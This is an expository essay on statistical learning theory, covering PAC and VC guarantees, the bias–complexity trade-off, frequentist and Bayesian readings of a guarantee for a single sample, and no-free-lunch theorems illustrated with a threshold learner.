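Uniform convergence justifies empirical risk minimization, the method of choosing a hypothesis with the lowest training error. Call the chosen hypothesis ĥ and the one with the lowest risk in the class h*, and suppose all gaps are at most g. Then

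- the risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus g
- the training error of ĥ is at most that of h*, because ĥ has the lowest
- the training error of h* is at most its risk plus g.

Together these give

risk of ĥ ≤ risk of h* + 2g.

This is the agnostic PAC guarantee. With fifty examples, 2g is 0.576, so the guarantee is useless for the threshold learner. With 5,000 examples, 2g is 0.058. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best threshold has a risk of 10%, and in at least 95% of samples of that size the learner's choice has a risk of at most 15.8%.

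Learning takes many more examples when even the best hypothesis may make mistakes. About 760 examples are enough to guarantee a risk of at most 1% for thresholds that fit, while the agnostic calculation calls for about 166,000 to get within one percentage point of the best threshold's risk. The first number grows in proportion to 1/ε and the second in proportion to 1/ε². If some hypothesis is perfect, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rival. But if the best hypothesis errs on a tenth of the examples, the learner has to tell a risk of 10% from one of 11% by counting mistakes, and such counts vary a good deal from sample to sample. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) gives lower limits on the error of any learning method, and empirical risk minimization matches them up to logarithmic factors in both cases, so the difference is not just a weakness of the proof.

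### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the inputs were all the real numbers between 0 and 100, there would be infinitely many thresholds, and both formulas above would give an infinite limit. But the learner's situation would hardly change, because a sample of fifty distinct inputs would still allow only 51 patterns of labels, and thresholds that produce the same pattern have the same training error. Seldin points out that the sample can influence which pattern the learner chooses, but not which hypothesis it chooses among those with the same pattern, so only the choice of pattern can favor a hypothesis that fits the sample by luck.

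Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof turns this observation into a guarantee by using a second, imaginary sample of n examples from the same source, called a ghost sample. A hypothesis with a training error far below its risk will probably do noticeably worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample. In Seldin's version, the probability that some hypothesis has a training error at least ε below its risk is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis does at least ε/2 worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample.

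Now only 2n inputs matter. Let m(2n) be the largest number of ways in which the class can label 2n inputs. For any one of these labellings, the mistakes among the 2n examples are equally likely to fall into the two halves in any arrangement. A random split seldom puts many more mistakes into one half than into the other, and the probability of a difference of ε/2 is at most e^(−nε²/8). By the union bound, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

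2 × m(2n) × e^(−nε²/8).

Whether this product shrinks as n grows depends on m(2n). Thresholds can label 2n inputs in only 2n + 1 ways, and the exponential term soon outweighs that growth. If the class can produce all 2^(2n) labellings, the product grows instead.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, separates these cases. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single input either label, but no threshold gives the smaller of two inputs a 1 and the larger a 0.

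For straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, the VC dimension is 3. The class shatters three points that form a triangle, meaning it can produce all eight labellings, because a line can cut off any corner or leave all three on one side. With four points, at least one labelling always fails. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. Lines cannot shatter three points in a row, but the VC dimension is still 3 because the definition requires only one set of three points that the class shatters.

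The VC dimension is not a count of adjustable numbers. Lines in the plane have more adjustable numbers than thresholds and also a higher VC dimension, but Sterkenburg mentions the sine curves sin(αx) as an exception. This class has only one adjustable number, α, but its VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on suitably placed points.

If a class has a finite VC dimension d, it can label n inputs in at most n^d + 1 ways. Below d inputs the number of labellings may double with each new input, but beyond d it grows only like a power of n. Mathematicians know this result as Sauer's lemma. Combined with the ghost-sample argument, it gives a limit for infinite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a risk of at most its training error plus

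√( 8 ln( 2((2n)^d + 1)/δ ) / n ).

For thresholds on the real line, the added term is 0.144 with 5,000 examples. With 50 examples it is 1.15, which makes the guarantee vacuous. At that sample size, (2n)^d + 1 happens to equal 101, the number of whole-number thresholds, but the ghost sample makes the added term exactly four times the earlier 0.288.

A finite VC dimension is also necessary. Sutherland proves that if the sample size is at most half the VC dimension, then for every learning method there is a source that some hypothesis in the class describes perfectly, but on which the method's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof resembles the birthday example. It takes a set of inputs that the class shatters, with twice as many inputs as the sample, and labels them by coin tosses, so the method can only guess the labels of inputs it has not seen. If the VC dimension is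 infinite, such a source exists for every sample size, though it may differ from one size to another.

These results make up what learning theorists call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For classes of functions with two labels, the following conditions are equivalent:

- the class has the uniform convergence property
- some method has a PAC guarantee for the class
- empirical risk minimization has one
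- the VC dimension is finite.

Sutherland's version adds that the same classes are learnable whether the PAC guarantee is agnostic or assumes realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is perfect. Assuming realizability can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Sterkenburg notes that in the agnostic case the required number is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors.

The theorem covers the worst case, since one sample size has to work for every distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe the resulting bounds as often rather loose, because strange distributions that never occur in practice may determine them. Some later bounds take the actual distribution of the inputs into account. For example, the Rademacher complexity of a class measures how closely, on average, its best-fitting hypothesis agrees with labels chosen by coin tosses on inputs drawn from that distribution.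 Bounds based on Rademacher complexity tend to be much tighter.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivations multiply the probabilities for separate examples, which requires the examples to be independent. They also assume that the sample and the fresh cases come from the same distribution. Seldin warns that the accuracy of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may change dramatically on tweets, although both are in English. Shalizi (2025) complains in the online notes *Learning Theory (Formal, Computational or Statistical)* that almost all the literature assumes i.i.d. data, when researchers need results for dependent examples.

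The class must not depend on the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a rule that shows why. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards. The rule is written after seeing the sample. It repeats the observed label for every input in the sample and predicts 1 everywhere else, so it fits the sample perfectly, but its risk is 50%. If we treated it as a class with a single hypothesis, the formula for fifty examples would limit its risk to ln(20)/50, or 6%. The formula doesn't apply, because (1 − ε)^n is the probability of a perfect score for a rule chosen in advance, and a rule built this way gets a perfect score on whatever sample it is built from.

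The same requirement explains why machine learning engineers set some examples aside. Suppose they train twenty candidates on one part of the data and compare them on 1,000 examples not used in training. However complicated the training was, the candidates are a class of twenty hypotheses fixed before those examples are used. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% probability none of the twenty has a risk more than 5.5 percentage points above its error on these examples.

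Hoeffding's inequality also requires a loss with a known upper limit. Counting mistakes meets this condition, since each example contributes either 0 or 1. The condition can fail when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a prediction rule costs a million dollars in one case out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest. The average cost is $100 per case, yet more than 99% of samples of fifty show no cost at all. Counting every mistake as 1 avoids the difficulty, but then a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm. Sterkenburg therefore lists whether the loss matches the learner's real goals among the things to check before relying on the theorem.

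### What the guarantee leaves open

A limit on the risk restricts how often a hypothesis errs, but not on which inputs. If the threshold learner chooses 44, a risk of at most 15% still allows that hypothesis to be wrong about 42 every time, as long as 42 does not come up too often. The theorist has no counterpart to the Bayesian's probability of 1/2 that 42 has label 1. A theorist who assumes realizability can conclude that 60 has label 1, because 44 has label 1 and 60 is larger. But this conclusion follows logically from the assumption and does not depend on the 95% guarantee.

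The guarantee does not identify the true function either. If all hundred inputs are equally likely, an error limit of 15% on its own allows any labelling that differs from the threshold 44 on at most fifteen inputs, and there are about 300 quadrillion of these. A learner who needs accurate predictions on typical cases may not mind, but a scientist who wants to know where the cut-off lies has more reason to be dissatisfied. Statisticians also disagree about what the 95% means once a particular sample has been drawn.

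An agnostic guarantee also doesn't establish whether the best hypothesis in the class is any good. High training errors suggest that it isn't. With 5,000 examples, uniform convergence makes it likely that no threshold has a risk more than 2.9 percentage points below its training error. If every training error is around 50%, as it would be under the even-number rule, the learner can conclude that no threshold is much better than a coin toss, but not which other class would do better.

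### Estimation error and approximation error

Learning theorists keep these two problems separate by splitting the risk of the chosen hypothesis into parts. The estimation error is how much the risk of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class. It arises because the learner sees only a finite sample, and the PAC guarantee limits it. The approximation error comes from the class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define it as how much the risk of the best hypothesis in the class exceeds that of the best possible prediction. Sterkenburg defines it as the whole risk of the best hypothesis in the class, which includes errors that no rule could avoid. The two definitions agree when there is no noise.

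Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and the true rule labels the inputs from 43 to 98 as 1 and the rest as 0. The best threshold is 43, which errs only on 99 and 100, so the approximation error is 2%. A learner could instead use the class of all intervals, in which each hypothesis labels one unbroken run of inputs as 1 and the rest as 0. This class contains the true rule, but it has 5,051 hypotheses instead of 101, and its VC dimension is 2 instead of 1. The table shows the guarantees for empirical risk minimization that hold with 95% probability, using the finite-class formula.

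| | Thresholds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 2.0% | 0% |
| Limit on estimation error, 500 examples | 18.2% | 22.1% |
| Limit on risk, 500 examples | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Limit on estimation error, 5,000 examples | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Limit on risk, 5,000 examples | 7.8% | 7.0% |

The learner gets a better guarantee from thresholds with 500 examples, even though no threshold is right, and from intervals with 5,000. These figures are upper limits, and the actual risks may be much lower. The learner can't fill in the first row, because that requires knowing the true rule. A class that is too small leads to underfitting, where even the best hypothesis misses much of the pattern, and one that is too large leads to overfitting, where the learner picks a hypothesis that matches accidents of the sample.

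### The case for simple classes

Machine learning researchers often cite learning theory in support of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three other computer scientists argued that following the razor yields hypotheses that probably predict well. Their reasoning resembles the finite-class bound. Only a small class of hypotheses have short descriptions, and a hypothesis that fits the data probably has a low risk if it comes from a small class.

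The flaw, as Sterkenburg explains, is that only the number of hypotheses matters, so an equally small class of hypotheses with very long descriptions has the same guarantee. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that simplicity was incidental to results of this kind. Whether a description is short also depends on the language it is written in.

For example, swapping the labels that all 101 thresholds give to odd numbers produces strange-looking rules, but there are still 101 of them, and the VC dimension is still 1. Sutherland makes the same point in general terms and concludes that the theory contains no objective notion of a simple hypothesis. The new class includes the even-number rule, which comes from the threshold that labels every input 1. If that rule is true, a learner who uses the new class has no approximation error, and its estimation error has the same limit as that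 of a learner who uses ordinary thresholds.

Sterkenburg argues that learning theory nevertheless supports a preference for simplicity, provided that the preference applies to classes. He takes a low VC dimension as a reasonable sign of simplicity, since such a class can match few patterns of data. The VC dimension also does not depend on how one describes the hypotheses. His "core argument" concerns a learner who has some prior knowledge about a problem and wants a method that works well relative to that knowledge. If "works well" means having a PAC guarantee, the fundamental theorem implies that such a method exists only for a class with a finite VC dimension. Lower dimensions give stronger guarantees, so the learner has a reason to express its prior knowledge in as simple a class as it can. The argument does not assume that the world is simple.

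Without the constraint expressed by "as it can", the argument would always recommend a class with only one hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0 and no estimation error because there is nothing to choose. Sterkenburg's constraint is that the class has to reflect what the learner knows. Someone who knows only that the label changes from 0 to 1 somewhere between 1 and 100 is not justified in adopting the class that contains only the threshold 42.

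The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that such results don't show how to choose the class, so a good outcome depends on happening to pick one that contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg accepts this, since the guarantee is relative to the class and no theorem shows that a class is right for the problem. He replies that people always begin an inquiry with some beliefs they do not seriously doubt, and that it is still worth knowing how to proceed from there. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the learning theorist in much the same position as a Bayesian who reasons well from a prior that nobody has justified.

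The argument is also unpersuasive when people know too little. If the only class they can justify is very large, its guarantee may be vacuous, and choosing a smaller one would mean claiming knowledge they do not have. Sterkenburg thinks that structural risk minimization, which uses training errors to help choose between several classes, eases this problem, although the learner must still choose the list of classes in advance.

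## Whether a guarantee about the method applies to the data in hand

The threshold learner has one sample of fifty examples, while the 95% in its guarantee is a share of all the samples of fifty it might have drawn. The guarantee therefore does not imply a 95% probability that the chosen threshold has a risk of at most 15%. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what such a guarantee does imply for a single sample.

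### Probability before and after sampling

In a PAC guarantee, the source of the data stays fixed and the sample varies. For every source that some threshold describes perfectly,

P(every threshold that fits the sample has a risk of at most 15.2% | source) ≥ 0.95.

In a posterior, the sample stays fixed and the truth varies:

P(threshold is 42 | sample) = 1/4.

The first probability is the same for all samples, even when a learner can see that its sample is unusually good or bad. Suppose the learner knows that all hundred inputs are equally likely and that some threshold is correct. Only the thresholds from 41 to 44 fit its sample, so each has a risk of at most 3%, and the guarantee certainly holds.

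Now suppose that the largest input labelled 0 had been 20 and the smallest labelled 1 had been 60. Every threshold from 21 to 60 would then fit the data. Whichever was the true one, at least one of the others would differ from it on 20 or more inputs, so the guarantee would fail. Only about two samples in a hundred billion miss all the inputs from 21 to 59, so these samples hardly affect the 95%, but a learner who drew one would know that the guarantee had failed.

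### The two-reading example

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, make the same point with an example that is less extreme. An instrument measures an unknown number θ, and each reading is equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1. Someone takes two independent readings. If they differ, the person guesses the midpoint. If they agree, the person guesses the reading minus 1. When θ is 9, there are four equally probable outcomes:

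| First reading | Second reading | Guess | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | No |

The method is right 75% of the time, whatever the value of θ. But the guess is certain to be right if the readings differ, and right only half the time if they agree. Berger and Wolpert grant that 75% is technically correct but think reporting it after seeing the readings "seems rather silly".

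Replacing 75% with 100% or 50% doesn't require a prior. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, points out that these two figures are also frequencies, the first over pairs of readings that differ and the second over pairs that agree. A posterior probability requires a prior as well. If both readings are 10, θ is either 9 or 11, and a Bayesian who previously thought 11 three times as probable as 9 will give the guess of 9 a probability of 25%. The figure for that guess is therefore 75% over all pairs of readings, 50% over pairs that agree, and 25% given this person's beliefs about this particular θ.

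The economist Aris Spanos considers the example rigged. In *Revisiting the Berger location model* (2012), he objects that the possible readings depend on θ, so the data alone can sometimes determine θ. In more typical problems, such as estimating the mean of a normal distribution, any data are possible whatever the mean. He adds that no frequentist would choose this method, because it meets no standard criterion of optimality and does not improve as data accumulate.

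The complaint about accumulating data is easy to answer. With n readings, a person can guess the midpoint of any two that differ, or subtract 1 from the shared value if all agree. This method fails only if every reading is θ − 1, which has probability 1/2^n. The complaint about possible readings is accurate, but it also applies to much of learning theory. When labels contain no noise, the labels that can occur depend on the true threshold, so anyone who dismissed all such problems would also have to dismiss the realizable case.

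Berger and Wolpert also have an example without this feature. A measurement x comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/2 and a mean of either −1 or 1. A statistician decides that the mean is 1 if x is at least 0, and is wrong 2.3% of the time under either mean. If x is 0, it is equally probable under both means. If x is 1, it is about 3,000 times as probable under a mean of 1 as under a mean of −1. The statistician's decision and the 2.3% error rate are the same in both cases.

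### Choosing which samples to count

Fisher thought that statisticians should calculate frequencies within a "relevant subset" of the possible samples. In 1977 Jack Kiefer proposed a formal version, in which the statistician divides all possible samples into groups beforehand and then reports the error rate for the group that contains the actual sample. Making the division in advance prevents people from quoting the rate for a subset only when it makes their result look better.

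In the normal example, a natural choice is to group each x with −x. The error rate within a group is 1/(1 + e^(8|x|)), which is nearly 1/2 when x is close to 0 and about 1 in 3,000 when x is 1. A Bayesian who initially considered the two means equally likely would calculate the same probability of error.

Learning theorists do something similar with bounds that depend on an observed feature of the sample. When a line separates two groups of points, for example, some bounds let a learner claim a lower risk if the points lie far from the line. However, the 95% confidence attached to such a bound is still the share of all possible samples for which the bound holds.

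Nobody has found a general rule for choosing the groups. Berger and Wolpert argue that anyone who accepts one group will find it hard to reject a smaller group inside it, and the smallest group contains only the actual sample, which leaves no frequency to calculate. Berger also retells the statistician Debabrata Basu's example of two competing groupings. The data are pairs of measurements with an unknown correlation. The first measurements alone carry no information about the correlation, so treating them as fixed seems reasonable. The same is true of the second measurements, but the two choices lead to different estimates.

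In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists could not condition on only some features of the data. He started from two principles that almost everyone accepted. One is that if a coin toss decides which of two laboratories analyses a substance, only the laboratory that did the work should matter to the conclusion. The other is that a summary containing all the information in the data about an unknown quantity can replace the data. From these he derived the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence about the unknown quantity lies in the probabilities that its possible values give to the actual data. Samples that could have occurred but did not are then irrelevant.

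Berger imagines two scientists who watch the same experiment produce nine successes and three failures. Both want to know whether successes are more common than failures, but one had planned to stop after twelve trials and the other after three failures. If successes and failures were equally likely, a result at least this extreme would have a probability of about 7% under the first plan and 3% under the second. By the usual 5% standard, only the second scientist has a significant result, although the data are identical. Under the likelihood principle, their unspoken plans make no difference.

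A PAC guarantee does not measure evidence under the likelihood principle, because it averages over samples that did not occur. Berger and Wolpert accept the principle and regard Bayesian analysis as the most sensible way to apply it. Others reject it because it conflicts with standard methods, and Mayo (2013) notes that Birnbaum himself came to reject it.

### David Wolpert's complaint

The physicist David Wolpert (not the Wolpert of the two-reading example) made a related complaint about learning theory. Its theorems bound the probability of a bad result given the true function, which the learner doesn't know. The learner wants the probability of a bad result given the data it has.

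The probability of error before the data are seen can be very different from the probability of error given the data. Suppose a company tests 1,000 prediction rules, each on fifty fresh examples, and keeps the ones that make no mistakes. The company doesn't know that 990 of the rules have a risk of 6% and the other ten are perfect. A rule with a risk of 6% passes with probability 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, so about 45 of the 990 will pass, along with the ten perfect ones. Before each test, the company can correctly say that a rule with a risk of 6% or more has at most about a 4.5% chance of passing. Yet about 82% of the rules that pass have a risk of 6%.

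By the definition of conditional probability,

P(rule is bad | it passes) = P(rule is bad and it passes) / P(it passes).

The guarantee limits only the numerator, which is 4.5% here. The denominator is about 5.5% because good rules are so rare, so the ratio is about 82%. The company might be able to use its past records to estimate how common good rules are. The threshold learner has no such records, so it would need a prior.

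The guarantee limits what a Bayesian can believe. It holds for every source that some threshold describes perfectly, so it also holds on average under any prior over such sources. Before seeing the data, a Bayesian who has such a prior and treats the examples as independent draws must therefore be at least 95% confident that the guarantee will hold. This Bayesian must also expect the posterior probability that it has failed to average at most 5% over the possible samples, and so must assign a probability of at most 10% to seeing a sample that raises it to 50% or more. The guarantee alone is not enough to determine whether the actual sample is one of these.

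Wolpert proves in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that reasoning alone cannot link a good fit to the sample with low error on inputs outside it. Anyone who relies on that link is therefore assuming something about the physical world.

### Neyman's rule of behaviour and Fisher's disjunction

Sterkenburg gave a similar warning in a 2026 paper on regularization, the practice of trading some fit for simplicity. Before sampling, a learner may know that the training error will probably be close to the risk. After sampling, it can't simply infer from a low training error that the risk of its chosen hypothesis is probably low. The sample and the hypothesis are now fixed, so this second "probably" has to express a degree of belief. Testing the hypothesis on separate examples gives a tighter bound but does not remove the difficulty. Sterkenburg mentions two arguments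 that could justify the inference, one in the style of Neyman and the other of Fisher. For the rest of the paper, he accepts that frequentist guarantees justify a method.

On Neyman's approach, the learner adopts a rule of behaviour, which is to always act as though the guarantee holds. In the long run, it will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Even a statistician who studies unrelated problems, such as spam one week and tumours the next, can expect at most about 5% of the guarantees to fail, provided the data are fresh each time. Neyman did not assign a probability to any single conclusion being correct.

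This suits a business that retrains its spam filter every week and cares mainly about its total losses. It is less helpful to someone who has a single problem or acts only on certain results. If the company with 1,000 rules treated every rule that passes as having a risk below 6%, it would draw a false conclusion in 4.5% of all tests, as guaranteed, but most of the rules it kept would be bad.

Fisher's argument does concern the particular sample. Either the guarantee holds for it, or something exceptional has happened. It is reasonable to rule out the exceptional, so the learner concludes that the guarantee holds. The weakness of this reasoning is that the alternative may require something even more exceptional. Berger and Wolpert describe an experiment with three possible results and two hypotheses:

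| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under hypothesis A | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Probability under hypothesis B | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% |

A scientist who rejects A after result 1 or 2, and B after result 3, will be wrong 1% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. If result 1 occurs, the scientist can argue in Fisher's style that either A is false or a one-in-a-hundred event has happened. But result 1 is nine times as probable under A as under B, so it is evidence for A, the hypothesis the scientist rejects. In a learning problem, too, the sample can show that something exceptional has happened, as it would for the learner whose sample left a gap from 21 to 59.

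### Reliable methods and justified beliefs

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni applied this idea to learning theory in their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*. Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debate the book at length in *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*.

Harman and Kulkarni prefer to assess a method of reasoning by how likely it is to reach correct conclusions. Results in learning theory establish this for some methods, such as empirical risk minimization over a class with a finite VC dimension. The common view is that people can justify their methods only by adjusting methods and beliefs until they fit together, but Harman and Kulkarni consider the results of this process fragile and unreliable.

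The philosopher Michael Strevens replied that this justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce, which he compares to wood shavings left on the floor after good carpentry. A traveller about to board an aircraft wants good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design, but on Strevens's reading, a learning theorist can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. Strevens adds that when labels are noisy, the truth is a set of probabilities, but the learner is looking for the yes-or-no rule that makes the fewest mistakes. The learner can therefore regard that rule as useful but not as true.

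Harman and Kulkarni reply that Strevens has confused two theories. Formal learning theory studies methods that reach the truth eventually, given an endless stream of data, whereas statistical learning theory is about classifying the next few cases. They also say that a learning method does provide one kind of evidential support, because the sample and the features of a new case together support the label that the method assigns to that case.

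The first reply resolves the complaint about "eventually", since PAC guarantees apply to samples of a definite size. The second reply is the very claim Strevens had questioned, that a method's reliability carries over to its individual conclusions. The two-reading example shows why this is hard to establish. When both readings are 10, the guess of 9 comes from a method that is right 75% of the time. It also comes from the narrower method of subtracting 1 from readings that agree, which is right half the time. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, because any belief results from many methods that differ in both generality and reliability.

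The statistician Glenn Shafer raised a similar problem about jurors. Each side's lawyers compare the case with a different set of earlier cases, and the juror has to decide which comparison is appropriate. Shafer thinks that philosophy and theories of subjective probability can contribute to solving this problem, but that machine learning does not.

Shafer objects mainly to the i.i.d. assumption, and he traces the issue to a 1703 exchange between Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz. Bernoulli wrote that if the younger person outlived the older in 1,000 pairs and the reverse happened in 500, one could safely conclude that the first outcome was twice as probable. Leibniz answered that new diseases might appear, so past deaths, however many, do not limit what can happen in the future. Shafer doubts that many real problems satisfy the assumption. He notes that researchers routinely shuffle their data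 sets before testing methods that depend on it, because in their original order the data would fail a test of exchangeability. He also says that the guarantees need "cosmic sample sizes" to be of interest.

Harman and Kulkarni reply that some problems, such as reading handwritten postal codes, come close to meeting the assumption, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. They say that applying it to jurors would require earlier verdicts that someone, perhaps an experienced judge, had marked as correct or incorrect. They add that they never meant learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning. This concession is sensible, but marking the old verdicts would not show which of them resemble the new case.

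### How often a 95% posterior is right

Frequentists can make a similar criticism of Bayesians. A conclusion with a posterior probability of 95% need not be right 95% of the time, as the example of the threshold learner whose prior favoured 41 showed.

In 1982, Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem applies to a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, sees what happens, and updates by Bayes's rule before the next forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. The forecaster must also be certain of being calibrated on any infinite subset of days chosen by a rule that uses only earlier information, such as all Mondays or all days that follow a storm.

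The proof relies on each forecast being the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, given everything that has happened so far, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster therefore expects the next error to be zero on average. Such errors tend to cancel, and their running average shrinks to zero with probability 1. But that probability is the forecaster's own, and the errors may not average out to zero in the actual weather.

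The spam forecaster who gives the next email a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k spam messages among n can fail in this way. Suppose that spam and genuine emails strictly alternate, starting with spam. The forecasts approach 1/2, and half of all emails are spam, so the forecaster looks well calibrated overall. But the forecast for every odd-numbered email is exactly 1/2, and all of those emails are spam. Because the forecaster assumes that order is irrelevant, they gave this pattern a probability of zero and will never notice it, however many alternating emails arrive.

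Good calibration does not show that a forecaster's prior was sensible. Shafer describes defensive forecasting, a technique he developed with Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura. The forecaster chooses each probability to pass a given statistical test however the weather turns out, without assuming that the weather follows any probability distribution. As with Dawid's theorem, the forecaster has to see each outcome before making the next forecast, so neither result helps a threshold learner that has to label new inputs without ever finding out whether it was right.

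Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue that a posterior in modern machine learning does not measure uncertainty until someone has checked it. They consider models with about as many parameters as training examples, or many more. In such models the data cannot outweigh the prior, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose one. They regard the posterior as a set of weights on candidate functions. A 95% interval means only that functions with 95% of the total weight make predictions inside it, which does not establish that the true value lies there.

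Melev and Kauermann propose judging a prior by its coverage. One trains the system on many samples from the same source, constructs a 95% prediction interval for each new case, and counts how many intervals contain the true label. The share should be at least 95%. A stricter version requires this coverage for the worst training sample, not just on average across samples. Melev and Kauermann admit that frequentists also have trouble with large systems. The usual way to measure how much an estimate varies is to refit the system on many resampled data sets, which takes too long when a single round of training is slow.

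Some Bayesians had already accepted the need for such checks. Gelman and Shalizi follow other statisticians in using frequencies to evaluate Bayesian methods, and they note that one can even see Bayesian inference as a way of finding methods with good frequency properties. They complain of having met Bayesians who refused to check their models because they believed that a model is subjective and so nobody can or should test it.

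Their own example is a study of how income affects voting in the fifty American states. They first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves, these did not match the survey responses, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian methods made it possible to fit the larger model even for states with few respondents, but they found the fault in the first model from the plots. On this view, Melev and Kauermann are right that a posterior needs checking, but one that passes can still be interpreted as a measure of uncertainty.

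A strict subjective Bayesian would reject the coverage test because it averages over training samples that did not occur. The test can also miss serious errors, for much the same reason that 75% is a poor report in the two-reading example. Suppose that the learner whose prior favoured 41 faces a true threshold of 44, and that all inputs are equally likely. The learner is at least 97% sure of a label for every input and is wrong only about 41, 42 and 43. Its coverage on this training sample is therefore 97%, which is above 95%. If the test counted only the inputs about which the learner had any doubt, its coverage would be zero.

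## Why both views need an assumption the data cannot supply

In the threshold example, the Bayesian's prior and the theorist's hypothesis class both contain only thresholds. Without this restriction, the fifty examples would support no conclusion about an input that is not among them. A short counting argument proves this for any problem with finitely many inputs and labels.

### Counting the functions that fit

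A function gives one of k labels to each of n inputs, so there are k^n functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of m different inputs. A function that fits must repeat those m labels but can give any labels to the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. If we also fix the label of one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give it that label. This number is the same whichever label we choose, so the functions that fit the data split evenly over the possible labels of any unseen input.

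Suppose the threshold learner's fifty examples all had different inputs. Then 2^50 labellings of the hundred inputs, about 1.1 quadrillion, fit the examples. Half of these labellings give the input 42 the label 1. Half also give the input 90 the label 1 if it was not in the sample, even though every threshold that fits the sample gives it that label.

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved the best-known ones in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A function labels each kind as tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Four functions fit these observations, because each of the two untried kinds may or may not be tasty. The table shows the share of untried kinds that each of two learners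 gets wrong.

| The truth about the untried kinds | Learner predicts neither is tasty | Learner predicts both are tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only the seventh is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the eighth is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other prediction gives the same four error rates in a different order, so its average is also 1/2. The same is true whatever labels the six tried kinds have, so the average is 1/2 over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds. A learner who extends the pattern therefore does no better on average than one who predicts the opposite.

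An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some of the functions that fit the data to others. A Bayesian who tries to avoid one by treating all k^n functions as equally likely at the start never learns, like the earlier learner whose prior treated every label as a separate coin toss. Each possible label of an unseen input still has probability 1/k, however many examples the learner sees.

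Without such an assumption, a theorist has to use the class of all functions. Some function in that class always fits the sample, but the limit on its risk is vacuous, like the 145% found for the hundred inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains that further testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the learner picks at random one of the labellings that fit the fifty examples and tests it on ten new inputs. The labelling passes with probability 1/1,024, so a learner who keeps drawing until one passes needs about a thousand attempts on average. The labelling that passes is correct on the sixty inputs checked so far, but no better than a coin toss on the other forty.

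### Why a small class is not enough

Learning theorists avoid this problem by choosing a small class, but there are many small classes. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and the labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19 as hours do on a clock. The learner sees that 4 has label 4, 8 has label 8 and 11 has label 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives the input 0 the label 0. But

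f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed inputs. It gives the input 0 the label 9.

Although f₂ is a cubic, it belongs to a class no larger than the class of straight lines. The full class of cubics can fit too much, since 19 of the 130,321 functions of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d fit the three examples, one for each possible label of the input 0. There are only 361 straight lines, of the form ax + b, and f₁ is the only one that fits. But there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and f₂ is the only one of these that fits. The finite-class formula depends on a class only through its size, so it gives both classes of 361 the same limit on the risk at every sample size. Their Rademacher complexities are equal too, because adding the same function to every member of a class doesn't change that measure.

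No guarantee covers the second class here, because it was plainly built from the three examples. But a learner who fixed the same class before seeing any data would have exactly the guarantee that the user of straight lines has. If the true function is f₂, that learner does well, and for most samples of three or more examples, no straight line will fit. If it is f₁, the reverse happens. We also can't simply prefer low-degree polynomials, because they fit some easily described functions very badly, such as the one that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten.

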